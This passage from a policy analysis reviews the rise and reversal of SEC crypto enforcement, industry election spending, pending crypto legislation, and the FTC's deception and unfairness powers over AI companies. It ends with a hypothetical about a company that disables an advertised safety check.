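| Bittrex suit, April 2023 | 6 | −4.4% | −9.3% | −25.2% |
| Coinbase insider trading case, July 2022 | 9 | −5.2% | −2.5% | +0.8% |

None of the falls after the insider trading case was statistically distinguishable from zero. The tokens were mostly small, and the defendants were individuals accused of trading on confidential information, so investors may not have expected exchanges to delist the tokens.

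The average depends heavily on a few episodes. Four complaints account for 31 of the 48 observations, and tokens that the SEC named on the same day tend to fall together, so the sample contains much less independent evidence than its size implies. The baseline is also sometimes poor. For FTT, the token of the FTX exchange, the estimation period runs from July to December 2022, which includes FTX's collapse.

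Comparing tokens with Bitcoin also creates a problem in the largest group, because Bitcoin rose sharply in late June 2023 after the asset manager BlackRock applied to launch a Bitcoin fund. A token that merely failed to rise with it would show an abnormal loss. But Bitcoin's rise does not easily explain the first reaction to the June suits. The 18 tokens named in them, excluding BUSD, had fallen more than 11% on average by the time Blockworks published *Alleged crypto securities tank alongside BNB after SEC suits*, while Bitcoin and Ether had each lost about 2%.

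These tokens fell most five and six days after the SEC sued, just after the brokerage app Robinhood said it would drop three of them. This suggests that much of the loss came from the expectation that Americans would soon be unable to buy the tokens. Many of the losses were temporary, and Blockworks' *Crypto assets shrug off SEC scrutiny, recovering from June lows* later described a rebound.

Saggu and colleagues read their results as evidence that the SEC harmed the investors it was supposed to protect. Holders lost money in the short run, but people who bought afterwards paid less. The fall in price also cannot show whether the SEC damaged a sound asset or corrected the price of one that had traded without legally required disclosures.

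### Where token sales, trading and developers went

Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, counted initial coin offerings by month in eight world regions from 2014 to 2021. Europe averaged 2.6 offerings a month before the SEC's July 2017 report on The DAO. After the report, it hosted about 14 more a month than would be expected from its earlier level and the worldwide boom.

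The same calculation for North America gives an increase of 1.3 a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas a move by sellers from the United States to Europe should have produced a drop. Leaving out Switzerland, Britain, Malta and three other crypto centres cuts Europe's gain to about six, so a good part of it went to places that were courting the industry with guidance or special laws. The data also record where a company registered, if it registered anywhere, and a founder in California can register in Switzerland without moving. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the SEC caused the change.

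Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker (2022) studied bans on coin offerings across 108 countries in *Ban, Boom, and Echo!* They found that a ban in one country briefly increased the number of low-rated offerings in others. Over a longer period it reduced offerings, especially low-rated ones, so average ratings rose. A ban is much harsher than a lawsuit, but this result does not fit well with the view that strict countries lose their best projects.

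Trading has moved less in response to regulation than the industry's warnings implied. In *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, Feinstein and Werbach looked for unusual changes in trading volume after dozens of regulatory actions in six jurisdictions and found almost none. *The Dog that Didn't Bark* (2020), their summary of the research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, plots Bitcoin trading on American exchanges around 23 major US actions. The changes were too small or too uncertain to tell apart from chance.

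Their data end before the enforcement campaign of 2021 to 2024 and cover only Bitcoin and Ether, which the SEC was not suing exchanges for listing. XRP's move to foreign exchanges is consistent with their finding, because American platforms had stopped offering the token.

Politicians and lobbyists most often cited the figures on software developers. Electric Capital's *Asia Leads in Crypto Developers While the U.S. Continues to Lose Ground* (2024) reported that the United States had 19% of the world's crypto developers, half its 2015 share. Electric Capital invests in crypto companies and presented the decline as a reason for Congress to act. It took locations from developers' profiles, and only about 110,000 of 366,000 developers gave one.

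The decline in North America's share of crypto developers does not fit the timing of the enforcement campaign well. The Defiant's *Developers Are Leaving the United States and Europe for Asia*, using Electric Capital's data, puts the share at 45% in 2015, about 27% in 2022 and about 23% in 2024. It fell by roughly 2.6 percentage points a year before the exchange suits and 2 points a year during them. Blockworks' *US Losing Ground on Blockchain Developer Share* reports that an earlier edition of the data put the United States alone at 29% in 2022, so revisions to the method can be larger than a year's change.

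The US share of developers can also fall without anyone leaving, if the number of developers grows faster in countries such as India or Vietnam. Fortune (2024) reported that the number of active developers worldwide dropped by about a quarter during 2023, to 22,266. That drop followed the 2022 price crash and the failure of FTX, which would have driven people out of crypto whatever the SEC did.

### Innovation abroad and risk at home

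Critics of the SEC said that enforcement drove innovation abroad. *The Unintended Consequences of SEC Crypto Enforcement Actions* (Saggu, Ante and Kopiec, 2025), an event study, argues that harsh measures push crypto activity offshore or underground, citing traders who moved to foreign exchanges after China's 2021 ban. The American evidence supports a narrower claim, that enforcement moved trading in particular tokens to foreign exchanges and probably encouraged some firms to incorporate or launch products elsewhere. Coinbase, for example, opened a derivatives exchange in Bermuda in May 2023 while keeping its American business. The evidence that enforcement moved developers abroad is weak, and none of these studies can separate the effect of American lawsuits from that of falling prices, cheaper engineers in Asia or the European Union's new crypto law, which came into force in June 2023.

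The SEC's defenders claimed the opposite, that enforcement kept fraud and risk out of the banking system. FTX's collapse did not bring down any large bank, though Silvergate and Signature, two smaller banks with many crypto customers, closed in March 2023. But the main barrier between crypto and the large banks was bank supervision rather than enforcement cases. In January 2023 the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators warned banks about the risks of holding crypto, and SEC accounting guidance from March 2022 had already made it expensive for banks to look after customers' tokens.

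Crypto lending is a better example for the SEC's defenders. The agency had already stopped Coinbase from launching a lending product and BlockFi from opening new accounts when BlockFi and two of its largest competitors, Celsius and Voyager, went bankrupt in 2022. Some savers who would otherwise have opened accounts kept their money, though nobody can count them, and the enforcement came too late for those who already had accounts.

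### Fairshake and the elections

The companies that could afford to fight the SEC also paid for a campaign to change Congress. Coinbase, Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz are the main backers of Fairshake, a super PAC. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Coinbase and Ripple had each given Fairshake $25 million for the 2026 elections by February 2026, according to DeFi Rate's *CLARITY Act Fact Sheet and Updates* (2026). Ripple's contribution was about a sixth of its legal bill.

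The industry spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024, according to *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026). Its main target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was a prominent critic of crypto. Brown lost, and Fairshake took credit almost immediately. Lang and Price (2026) wrote in *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* that the industry had helped elect dozens of friendly lawmakers, who later passed a 2025 law on stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value against the dollar. Fairshake had also backed 12 of the 22 sponsors of the CLARITY Act, which passed the House 294 to 134 in July 2025.

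It is hard to say how much of this resulted from the spending. Fairshake chose candidates who already favoured crypto, so their later votes do not show that it changed anyone's mind. Brown might have lost even without any crypto spending, since Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points in 2024. Some of Fairshake's influence probably came from politicians' fear that it would target them next. The presidential election mattered most to the firms the SEC was suing, because it decided who would run the agency, and Fairshake had stayed out of that race.

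In 2026 the crypto committees spent more than before but with less success. They spent more than $170 million of the roughly $260 million they had available, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Other counts reach about $200 million, possibly because they include money raised but not yet spent.

| Race | Crypto spending | Result for the industry |
|---|---|---|
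| Ohio Senate | $64 million for Jon Husted and against Brown | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $13.5 million against Dan Osborn | Won |
| Illinois Senate, Democratic primary | $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton | Lost |
| Kentucky Senate, Republican primary | Nearly $8 million for Andy Barr | Won |
| Wisconsin, 1st House district | Nearly $2 million for Bryan Steil and against Mitchell Berman | Lost |
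| Texas Senate | $1.4 million for Ken Paxton and against James Talarico | Lost |

Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted slightly differently and found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and ten of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates. Two of the House members who lost despite its support, Steil and Bill Huizenga of Michigan, had sponsored the CLARITY Act, and Steil chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets.

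Neither the earlier wins nor the losses clearly show the money's effect, because Republicans did well across the country in 2024 and Democrats did in 2026. Brown faced heavy crypto spending in both years and did about as well as the national mood would suggest. The spending also failed to win over Senate Democrats before the 2026 election. None of them voted in September to advance the CLARITY Act, despite the industry's regular threats to repeat what it had done to Brown.

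AI companies have started using the same method. Fortune (2026) reported that Think Big, a committee with AI industry money, spent more than $1 million on a House candidate who lost in the Illinois primaries that March, and that Fairshake also spent money on the race. White puts the two industries' combined spending on the midterms at $250 million, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI.

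## How crypto policy was reversed after 2024

Gensler left the SEC on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The next day Mark Uyeda, a Republican commissioner who had become acting chairman, created a Crypto Task Force, led by Peirce, to draft a regulatory framework. Two days later the SEC withdrew the 2022 accounting guidance that had made it expensive for banks to hold customers' tokens. In February Peirce invited written answers to dozens of questions about crypto. Paul Atkins, a former commissioner who had advised crypto firms, became chairman in April.

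The SEC also reduced its capacity to bring cases. It replaced its crypto enforcement unit with one that also covers AI and hacking, and cut the staff from 50 to about 30, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *SEC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* (2025). In March the commissioners took back the power to open formal investigations, which the head of enforcement had held since 2009, so staff now need the commissioners' approval to issue subpoenas. Pham, by then the CFTC's acting chair, announced in February that her agency would also stop regulating by enforcement. In April the Justice Department told prosecutors, in a memo titled "Ending Regulation By Prosecution", not to use criminal cases to regulate crypto.

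### The cases the SEC dropped

The SEC normally drops a suit only when the facts or the law have changed. In 2025 it dropped seven crypto suits because its policy had changed. Stewart, Klein and Liu (2025) called this "without recent precedent" in *Recent Dismissals Offer Insights into SEC's Current Enforcement Strategy*. The SEC dropped an eighth suit in January 2026.

| Defendant | Date dropped | What the SEC had alleged |
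|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | Feb 27, 2025 | Ran an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency; sold staking without registering it |
| Consensys | Mar 27, 2025 | Acted as an unregistered broker through its MetaMask wallet |
| Cumberland DRW | Mar 27, 2025 | Dealt in more than $2 billion of tokens without registering |
| Kraken | Mar 27, 2025 | Ran an unregistered exchange; mixed customers' money with its own |
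| Dragonchain | Apr 24, 2025 | Sold unregistered tokens |
| Ian Balina, a crypto promoter | May 1, 2025 | Sold unregistered tokens and hid that the issuer was paying him |
| Binance | May 29, 2025 | Ran an unregistered exchange; misled customers |
| Gemini | Jan 23, 2026 | Sold an unregistered lending product |

All eight dismissals were "with prejudice", so the SEC cannot bring the same claims against the same defendant again. Without that bar, an SEC chair appointed by a new president in 2029 could have refiled the Coinbase complaint, although by then it would have been too late to seek penalties for most of the conduct the complaint described.

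The dismissals give Coinbase and Binance only limited protection. The Coinbase agreement covers the alleged conduct only up to the date of filing, according to *SEC Announces Dismissal of Civil Enforcement Action Against Coinbase* (2025) in NYU's SEED database. Coinbase kept running the same business afterward, so a later SEC could in principle sue over trades made since then. The Binance agreement covers the conduct alleged in the SEC's complaint, according to FXStreet's *SEC agrees to dismiss lawsuit against Binance without further charges* (2025). Neither agreement protects other companies or binds states or private plaintiffs.

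At first the SEC avoided saying that its old cases had been wrong. Seward & Kissel's *SEC v. Coinbase. SEC Leaves the Field* quotes its statement that it was dropping the Coinbase suit to help "reform and renew its regulatory approach", and that the decision was not based "on any assessment of the merits". Baker McKenzie's *Cryptocurrency Winds of Change Keep Blowing Under the New SEC* (2025) noted much the same wording for Consensys, Cumberland and Kraken. By April 2026 the SEC was more critical. Its annual enforcement results, republished in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), grouped seven crypto registration cases, apparently the ones it had dropped in 2025, with record-keeping and dealer cases. The agency said that all the cases in the group reflected a "misinterpretation of the federal securities laws" and had identified no direct harm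 to investors.

Stewart and colleagues reported that the SEC was giving up "registration-only" matters, those without any allegation of fraud. That description fits Binance poorly, because the SEC had also accused Binance of misleading customers and dropped that claim along with the rest. The SEC (2025) said only that dismissal was appropriate "as a policy matter".

The SEC's dismissal of its case against Gemini is easier to explain. Gemini, a New York exchange, had passed customers' crypto to a lender called Genesis, which froze withdrawals in November 2022 and later went bankrupt. By 2026 customers had received all of their tokens back, and Baker McKenzie's *The Rise and Fall of the SEC's Case Against the Winklevoss's Gemini* (2026) reports that the dismissal agreement cited this. Zagaris's *SEC Dismisses Case against Cryptocurrency Entity Operated by Trump Backers* (2026) reports that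 the agreement also took account of Gemini's settlements with state authorities. Gemini's founders had supported Trump, but the repayment alone could explain the decision.

### Staff statements

On the day the SEC dropped the Coinbase suit, its staff published a statement that sales of meme coins fall outside federal securities law, according to a timeline by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Meme coins are tokens based on jokes or celebrities, usually with no project behind them, so the staff reasoned that buyers were not relying on anyone's managerial work. Trump had launched his own meme coin three days before taking office. Staff statements on Bitcoin mining and fully backed stablecoins followed in March and April.

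On May 29, the day the SEC dropped the Binance suit, its staff concluded that a staking service does not sell securities if the provider acts only as the customer's agent and does not fix or guarantee the reward. Coinbase had made largely the same argument since 2023. Kraken's old programme, which advertised returns and reserved the right to pay nothing, might still have failed the staff's conditions.

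Caroline Crenshaw, then the SEC's only Democratic commissioner, objected that the staking statement ignored rulings in the SEC's own cases, where Judges Failla and Jackson had both let staking claims proceed. The new leadership had criticised Gensler for making policy without public comment, but the staff issued these statements without public comment too. Unlike an enforcement action, a permissive statement punishes nobody, so a company that dislikes it has nothing to challenge, and customers who lose a protection have no practical way to take the staff to court.

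### The end of the Ripple case

The SEC could easily drop its cases against Coinbase and Binance because neither had reached a final judgment, but its case against Ripple had. In May 2025 the SEC and Ripple agreed that Ripple would pay only $50 million of its $125 million penalty, and they asked Judge Torres to approve the change and lift the injunction against future violations.

The judge refused to lift the injunction against Ripple or reduce its $125 million penalty. Quoting the Supreme Court, she wrote that a final judgment is "not merely the property of private litigants", according to *Court denies Ripple's request to reduce $125 million penalty* (American Banker, 2025). She also reminded the SEC that it had argued strongly that Ripple's misconduct was reckless and likely to continue. *Judge Denies SEC's Renewed Motion to Lift Injunction Against Crypto Asset Firm* (Mealey's, 2025)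 reports that she found the parties had not shown the exceptional circumstances that would outweigh the public interest in the judgment.

On August 7, 2025, the SEC and Ripple dropped their appeals, which left the full penalty and the injunction in force. Several financial firms asked the SEC to soften their older record-keeping settlements because firms that settled later had got easier terms, but it declined, according to Holland & Knight. Ripple and the firms that settled early therefore generally stayed bound, while Coinbase and Binance, whose cases the SEC dropped before any judgment, paid the SEC nothing.

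### A statute for stablecoins

Trump signed the GENIUS Act on July 18, 2025. It is the only major crypto law Congress has passed, and it covers only stablecoins used for payment. Issuers need a licence from a federal or state regulator. They must back each dollar of stablecoins with a dollar of cash, short-term Treasury debt or similarly safe assets, and publish the make-up of this reserve every month. They may not pay interest to holders. If an issuer fails, holders have first claim on its reserve. The Act takes effect by January 18, 2027 at the latest.

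The Act also provides that a stablecoin from a licensed issuer is neither a security nor a commodity under the main federal statutes. The SEC and CFTC could no longer give such a token conflicting classifications, as they had with BUSD. Agencies cannot withdraw this provision, and Congress would have to pass another law to change it. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the Act a "light-touch approach", according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

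### The interpretation of March 2026

For other tokens, the SEC had to work within the *Howey* test. On March 17, 2026, it and the CFTC jointly published an interpretation that separates a token from the arrangement for selling it. A token that is not itself a security can become "subject to" an investment contract when its issuer persuades people to invest by promising managerial work from which they would reasonably expect a profit. Securities law then governs that contract.

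The storage company in the earlier example would still have to register its first sale or find an exemption. But the SEC would no longer describe the tokens themselves as securities, as it effectively did when it listed 13 tokens in the Coinbase complaint. The new position is close to Jackson's reasoning in the Binance case.

The interpretation is more authoritative than the 2019 staff framework it replaced, because the commissioners themselves issued it. But it does not bind judges, who since *Loper Bright* must interpret the statute independently, and a later commission could withdraw it. If that happened, a company that had relied on it would have a much better fair notice defence than Coinbase had, because it could point to an official statement in its favour, as Fox and ABC did.

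### Regulation Crypto Assets

A formal rule would give companies firmer protection. Under section 19 of the Securities Act, a company that follows an SEC rule in good faith is shielded from liability even if the SEC later repeals the rule or a court strikes it down. On August 18, 2026, the SEC proposed Regulation Crypto Assets, its first rule written specifically for token sales. The commissioners approved the 402-page release without a public meeting, after cancelling one the week before, according to the legal blog post *SEC Proposes Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026).

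The proposal has three main parts, which WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026) describes:

- A startup exemption would let a new project raise up to $5 million over four years without registering.
- A fundraising exemption would allow up to $75 million in any 12 months.
- A "safe harbour" would give an issuer a way to end its token's connection with an investment contract.

Covington's *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) says projects using the startup exemption could advertise and sell to ordinary investors after filing a notice with the SEC. It says they would also have to publish regular disclosures. The fundraising exemption borrows from Regulation A, which Blockstack used in 2019, and divides offerings into two tiers, the first capped at $20 million.

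These limits would have covered some of the SEC's past targets but not the largest. Munchee wanted to raise $15 million and the storage company $10 million, so both would have fit in the first tier. Kik's $98 million would have exceeded the annual cap unless it had sold part of the offering under an existing private exemption. Telegram's $1.7 billion would have far exceeded it.

Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026) explains that, to use the safe harbour, an issuer would have to certify on Form TR that it had finished, or permanently stopped, the managerial work it had promised. The form would supply a date for the change, which Hinman's 2018 speech had left out. A company that gave up halfway could also file it, so buyers could lose the continuing disclosures when they had most reason to want them.

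The proposal would leave much of the old uncertainty. It does not define "investment contract", so the *Howey* test would still determine who needs an exemption, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed SEC Regulation Crypto Assets*. It also does not set out how an exchange or broker should register, which was the industry's strongest complaint under Gensler.

Comments on the SEC's crypto offering plan closed on October 20, 2026. States and watchdog groups called the plan dangerous and told the SEC to withdraw it, while crypto companies asked for higher limits, according to Law360's *SEC Crypto Offering Plan Draws State Outcry, Industry Ideas*. Ripple urged the agency to finish the rule and clarify how it applies to trading, and the consumer group Public Citizen wanted it withdrawn, according to EconoTimes' *Ripple Urges SEC to Finalize Crypto Proposal With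 Trading Clarifications* (2026). The SEC must consider the comments before the commissioners can vote on a final version.

A final rule would probably face a lawsuit over the SEC's authority. The two exemptions look fairly safe, because in 1996 Congress gave the SEC a general power to exempt transactions from the Securities Act. The safe harbour is more open to challenge, because it would define when an investment contract ends, a question judges now decide for themselves.

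The most contested part may be the preemption of state law. The proposal would override state registration requirements for the exempt offerings and for some later trades. In 2016 a federal appeals court let the SEC override state registration rules for larger Regulation A offerings because Congress had given the SEC the power to define "qualified purchasers". Extending this to resales between strangers is a bigger step, and the states have an obvious reason to contest it.

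Atkins has acknowledged that, even with a rule, legislation "remains indispensable" to stop a "future rogue regulator" from undoing the SEC's work, according to Charltons Quantum, a legal publication.

### The CLARITY Act

The CLARITY Act, the main market structure bill, would divide oversight of crypto trading between the SEC and CFTC. It would give most of the authority to the CFTC, which could then require spot exchanges to register. Neither agency can do this today if the tokens on an exchange are not securities, so the SEC's new reading of the law widens the gap until Congress acts. Coinbase had spent years resisting the only agency that tried to supervise it. Just before the Senate voted, its vice chair, Ryan VanGrack, complained that tens of millions of Americans were buying "products that don't have clear regulatory oversight", according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered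 a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026).

The House passed the bill 294 to 134 in July 2025, with 78 Democrats in favour. It then slowed in the Senate, where two committees share responsibility for it. The Banking Committee postponed its vote in January 2026 after Coinbase withdrew its support, partly over proposed limits on the rewards exchanges pay to customers who hold stablecoins. The committee later approved the bill 15 to 9, with at least two Democrats voting for it.

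On September 15, 2026, the Senate voted 49 to 50 on whether to begin debating the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. CBS News reported that no Democrat voted to begin debate and four Republicans voted against it. Even with the support of all 53 Republicans, the bill would have needed seven Democrats.

According to NPR, opponents thought the bill was too lenient and had too few safeguards, and they objected to handing most of the market to the CFTC, a much smaller regulator than the SEC. Industry executives denied that they preferred the CFTC in order to escape scrutiny. During the negotiations, Democrats had also sought limits on crypto businesses owned by senior officials, because Trump's family has profited from its own tokens. EconoTimes pointed out in *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026) that the vote was only on whether to start debate,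 so senators never voted separately on provisions such as the rules against market manipulation.

The November 2026 elections made the CLARITY Act much less likely to pass. Democrats won both chambers, and unless it passes first, the bill expires on January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins (Daodu 2026, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*). Supporters would then have to start again in a Democratic House. The bill was still pending in mid-November, when Senator Cynthia Lummis, a leading Republican sponsor who is retiring in January, was arguing that it would close a loophole Democrats had complained about.

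DefiLlama Research and the exchange Bybit judged in a report that the outgoing Senate could still pass the bill but probably would not (Bulusu 2026, *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process*). Joseph Chalom, who runs the crypto company Sharplink, expects the bill to stay stalled until 2028 (EconoTimes 2026, *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028*).

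### What outlived the reversal

Private plaintiffs could continue their suits without the SEC. The class action against Coinbase is proceeding over tokens the company sold from its own inventory, and a similar suit against Binance, which an appeals court revived in 2024, continued after the SEC dropped its own case. Norton Rose Fulbright (2025) expected more private suits if there were no clear rules. But buyers have less time to sue and narrower rights than the SEC, and defendants can now cite the SEC's interpretation against them.

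Ten states brought actions over Coinbase's staking service on the day the SEC sued the company in June 2023. After the SEC withdrew its suit, several of them, beginning with Vermont, dropped theirs. But in April 2025, Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, sued Coinbase under state securities law, which the SEC does not control, arguing that states had to fill the gap left by federal regulators. His suit revived much of the theory the SEC had just abandoned. The preemption in Regulation Crypto Assets could limit similar suits over future sales, though federal law generally leaves states free to pursue fraud.

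Federal fraud cases also continued. In 2025 the SEC charged Unicoin, a New York company, and four current or former executives with misleading investors about certificates that supposedly carried rights to its tokens. It also charged PGI Global's founder, Ramil Palafox, over an alleged $198 million scheme and accused him of taking more than $57 million for himself. Do Kwon, Terraform's founder, pleaded guilty to criminal fraud that August, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in December.

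The SEC can police fraud only where securities are involved, however, so each statement that narrows the definition of a security also narrows the agency's power over fraud. Under the staff's 2025 reasoning, if a meme coin's promoter lies to buyers, the SEC must leave the matter to the CFTC, which can sue over fraud in spot sales, and to federal prosecutors, the states and the buyers themselves.

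## What the FTC Act allows against an AI company

To win a registration case, the SEC first had to show that the token sale involved a security. The FTC has no comparable first step with AI, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices by nearly every for-profit business, including companies that sell chatbots. The exceptions are a few kinds of business, such as banks, that other agencies supervise. The harder questions are what the FTC must prove and what it can then make the company do.

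Congress left "unfair" and "deceptive" undefined because it expected any list of bad practices to go out of date. In later letters to Congress, the FTC set out a test for each term, and conduct that meets either test breaks the law. Section 5 also bans unfair methods of competition, which is a matter for competition law.

### Deception

The test for deception that the FTC (1983) still uses requires that a company said, omitted or did something likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was misled or that the company meant to mislead. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. An omission counts only if it makes something else misleading, so a developer that never mentions safety testing has not necessarily deceived anyone.

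The FTC judges a claim from the viewpoint of a reasonable consumer. If a company aims a product at children or very ill people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. A seller is not responsible for every foolish reading. The FTC's standard example is that a seller may call a pastry Danish even if it was not made in Denmark. Obvious exaggeration is also usually allowed. A correction in small print may not be enough to make up for a false headline.

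The claim must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and generally presumes the same of claims about safety. A slogan such as "the world's friendliest assistant" is probably puffery, but "We test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons" is a factual statement about safety, and the FTC could sue if it were false. The company could still try to rebut the presumption, for example by arguing that few subscribers read a technical safety policy written for governments and researchers.

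Companies also need a reasonable basis for factual claims when they make them, so advertising an unmeasured accuracy rate can be deceptive. In a policy statement it proposed in July 2026, the FTC said inaccurate chatbot output does not necessarily break the law, but a company may deceive consumers by misrepresenting how likely such output is (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*).

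### Unfairness

The FTC can find a practice unfair regardless of what the company said about it. In the 1970s it used this power against practices that it thought violated "public policy", and it proposed restricting television advertising to children. Congress objected strongly. The FTC later said that it had misused this power, and that it almost entirely avoided unfairness cases in the 1990s.

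The FTC (1980) responded to Congress with a narrower test for unfairness, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Substantial injury usually means lost money or a danger to health or safety. A small loss to many people can be enough, but emotional distress ordinarily is not. The FTC excludes speculative harm but accepts "a significant risk of concrete harm". In 1973, for example, it settled with Philip Morris, which had distributed free sample razor blades in a way that let small children get them.

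Whether an injury is avoidable depends largely on what users can see. They have a chance to avoid a chatbot's worst answers if it is openly sold as unfiltered, but not if they cannot tell that its filter has failed.

On the last element, an AI company would argue that its product is widely useful. The FTC would reply that only the benefits of the particular practice count, such as the money or time saved by leaving out a safeguard. But the 1980 test also considers the burdens of a remedy, including weaker incentives to innovate, and the company could raise those too.

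### From a demand to an order

The FTC normally compels evidence in a consumer-protection investigation by issuing a civil investigative demand, which can require documents, written answers and testimony. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives in October 2026. A company that objects can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If they refuse and the company still won't comply, the FTC must ask a federal judge to enforce the demand, and the company is in contempt only if it disobeys the judge's order. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, even when it suspects nobody of breaking the law.

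To bring a case, the commissioners need only a "reason to believe" that a violation has occurred or is occurring. The FTC (2025) describes two ways they can then proceed.

The in-house route works much as it does at the SEC. If the company signs a consent order, the FTC normally takes public comments on it for 30 days before deciding whether to make it final. If the company fights, the commissioners who review the judge's decision may be the ones who approved the complaint. If it loses, the FTC's order requires it to stop the practice but carries no fine.

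The Supreme Court's ruling in *Jarkesy* probably affects the FTC less than it did the SEC, because the order carries no fine and the FTC already has to go to federal court for penalties.

The FTC can instead skip its own process and ask a federal judge for an injunction under section 13(b) of the Act. If a company violates the injunction, the judge can hold it in contempt and order it to compensate customers. For about 40 years, the FTC also used section 13(b) to recover money for consumers in its first case against a company.

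### AMG Capital and the limits on money

Scott Tucker's companies made short-term loans online. A customer who borrowed $300 appeared to owe $390, but under the fine print the loan renewed automatically unless the customer opted out, and the total could reach $975. Between 2008 and 2012 the companies made more than five million loans and collected over $1.3 billion in deceptive charges. The FTC sued under section 13(b), and a judge ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion.

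*AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), a unanimous Supreme Court decision, held that section 13(b) of the FTC Act does not allow the agency to obtain refunds or surrendered profits. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that the section authorises only an "injunction" and is aimed at present and future violations. Congress had separately provided for refunds in section 19, with conditions attached, and he reasoned that it was unlikely to have done so if the FTC could already get the same money without meeting them. The FTC had constantly used section 13(b) to recover money, and in fiscal 2019 its federal court cases produced $723.2 million in refunds and surrendered profits.

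Justice Breyer wrote that the FTC could ask Congress for the power to seek monetary relief under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In July 2021 the House passed a bill to restore that power, but the Senate did not pass it.

To get refunds under section 19, the FTC must usually begin an in-house case within three years of the violation and obtain a final order. It then has one year to sue in federal court, where it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A careless but honest mistake would probably not meet that standard.

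The FTC can get fines mainly when a company breaks an existing order or rule. It normally can't get them just because a company ran a deceptive advertisement, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744* explains. The maximum fine is $53,088 per violation, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). That amount didn't change in 2026 because the government made no inflation adjustment, according to another agency's notice in the Federal Register (2026).

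Under more specific laws, the FTC can seek a fine in its first case against a company. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, for instance, requires websites that sell automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the material terms before charging anyone. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty under that law in September 2025, along with $1.5 billion in refunds, over how it signed people up for Prime.

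The FTC can also fine a company that was not a party to the original case, but only if the FTC has already found the practice unlawful in a contested in-house proceeding and the company actually knew that such conduct was unlawful. The FTC usually proves that knowledge by showing that it sent the company a copy or summary of the decision. Settlements don't count, so the FTC cannot use a consent order with one AI developer to fine another.

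### Deleting models and data

In some settlements, the FTC has made companies delete improperly collected data and the algorithms they trained on it. It did this in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. In a 2023 joint statement, the FTC and three other agencies cited such deletions as evidence that existing law applied to automated systems, according to the National Law Review's *The Federal Trade Commission and Artificial Intelligence*.

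Having to delete a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train could be a far heavier sanction than a fine for a developer whose main asset is that model. Deletion suits cases in which the company obtained its training data unlawfully, because the company would continue to benefit from the violation by using the model. It is hard to justify when the violation is a false advertisement about an otherwise lawful model.

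Companies have accepted deletion in settlements, so courts have rarely tested it. A developer that fought it would probably cite *AMG* and argue that deletion is another way of taking away past gains. The FTC would answer that deletion prevents future harm from data the company should never have had. The outcome is uncertain, and a court might well order the developer to remove the data and retrain the model instead.

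### A safeguard that was switched off

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant to 200,000 subscribers at $20 a month. The company claims on its sales page that a separate system checks every answer about medicines before the user sees it. In March the company switches the check off because it slows the assistant down, but leaves the claim up for five months.

The FTC would use a civil investigative demand to get the sales page, the system's logs and staff messages about the decision. The page makes an express claim that a reasonable customer would take literally, and the logs show it was false. The FTC would presume the claim was material because it was express and about safety. It would not have to find a subscriber who took the wrong dose.

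The company's best defence would be that it had replaced the check with something about as good. The claim would still be false in its details, but the company could argue that the difference would not have mattered to buyers. Arguing that the terms of service said features might change would help much less.

If users had received dangerous answers, the FTC could add an unfairness claim. It would need evidence that the missing check caused or was likely to cause injury. It would also have to show that users could not reasonably have avoided the injury, which would be easy because subscribers who believed the check was running had no reason to check the answers themselves. Finally, the injury must outweigh any benefit to consumers, and a slightly faster product would be a small benefit compared with the harm of poisoning.

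A first case would probably end in an order forbidding the company to misrepresent its safety features. The order might also require it to keep records and have an outsider review its safeguards. Such orders commonly last 20 years. The company would not be fined for breaking Section 5 itself. If the subscriptions renewed automatically, the FTC might seek a fine under the online shoppers' law by arguing that the false claim concerned a material term, but the company would have good grounds to contest that reading.

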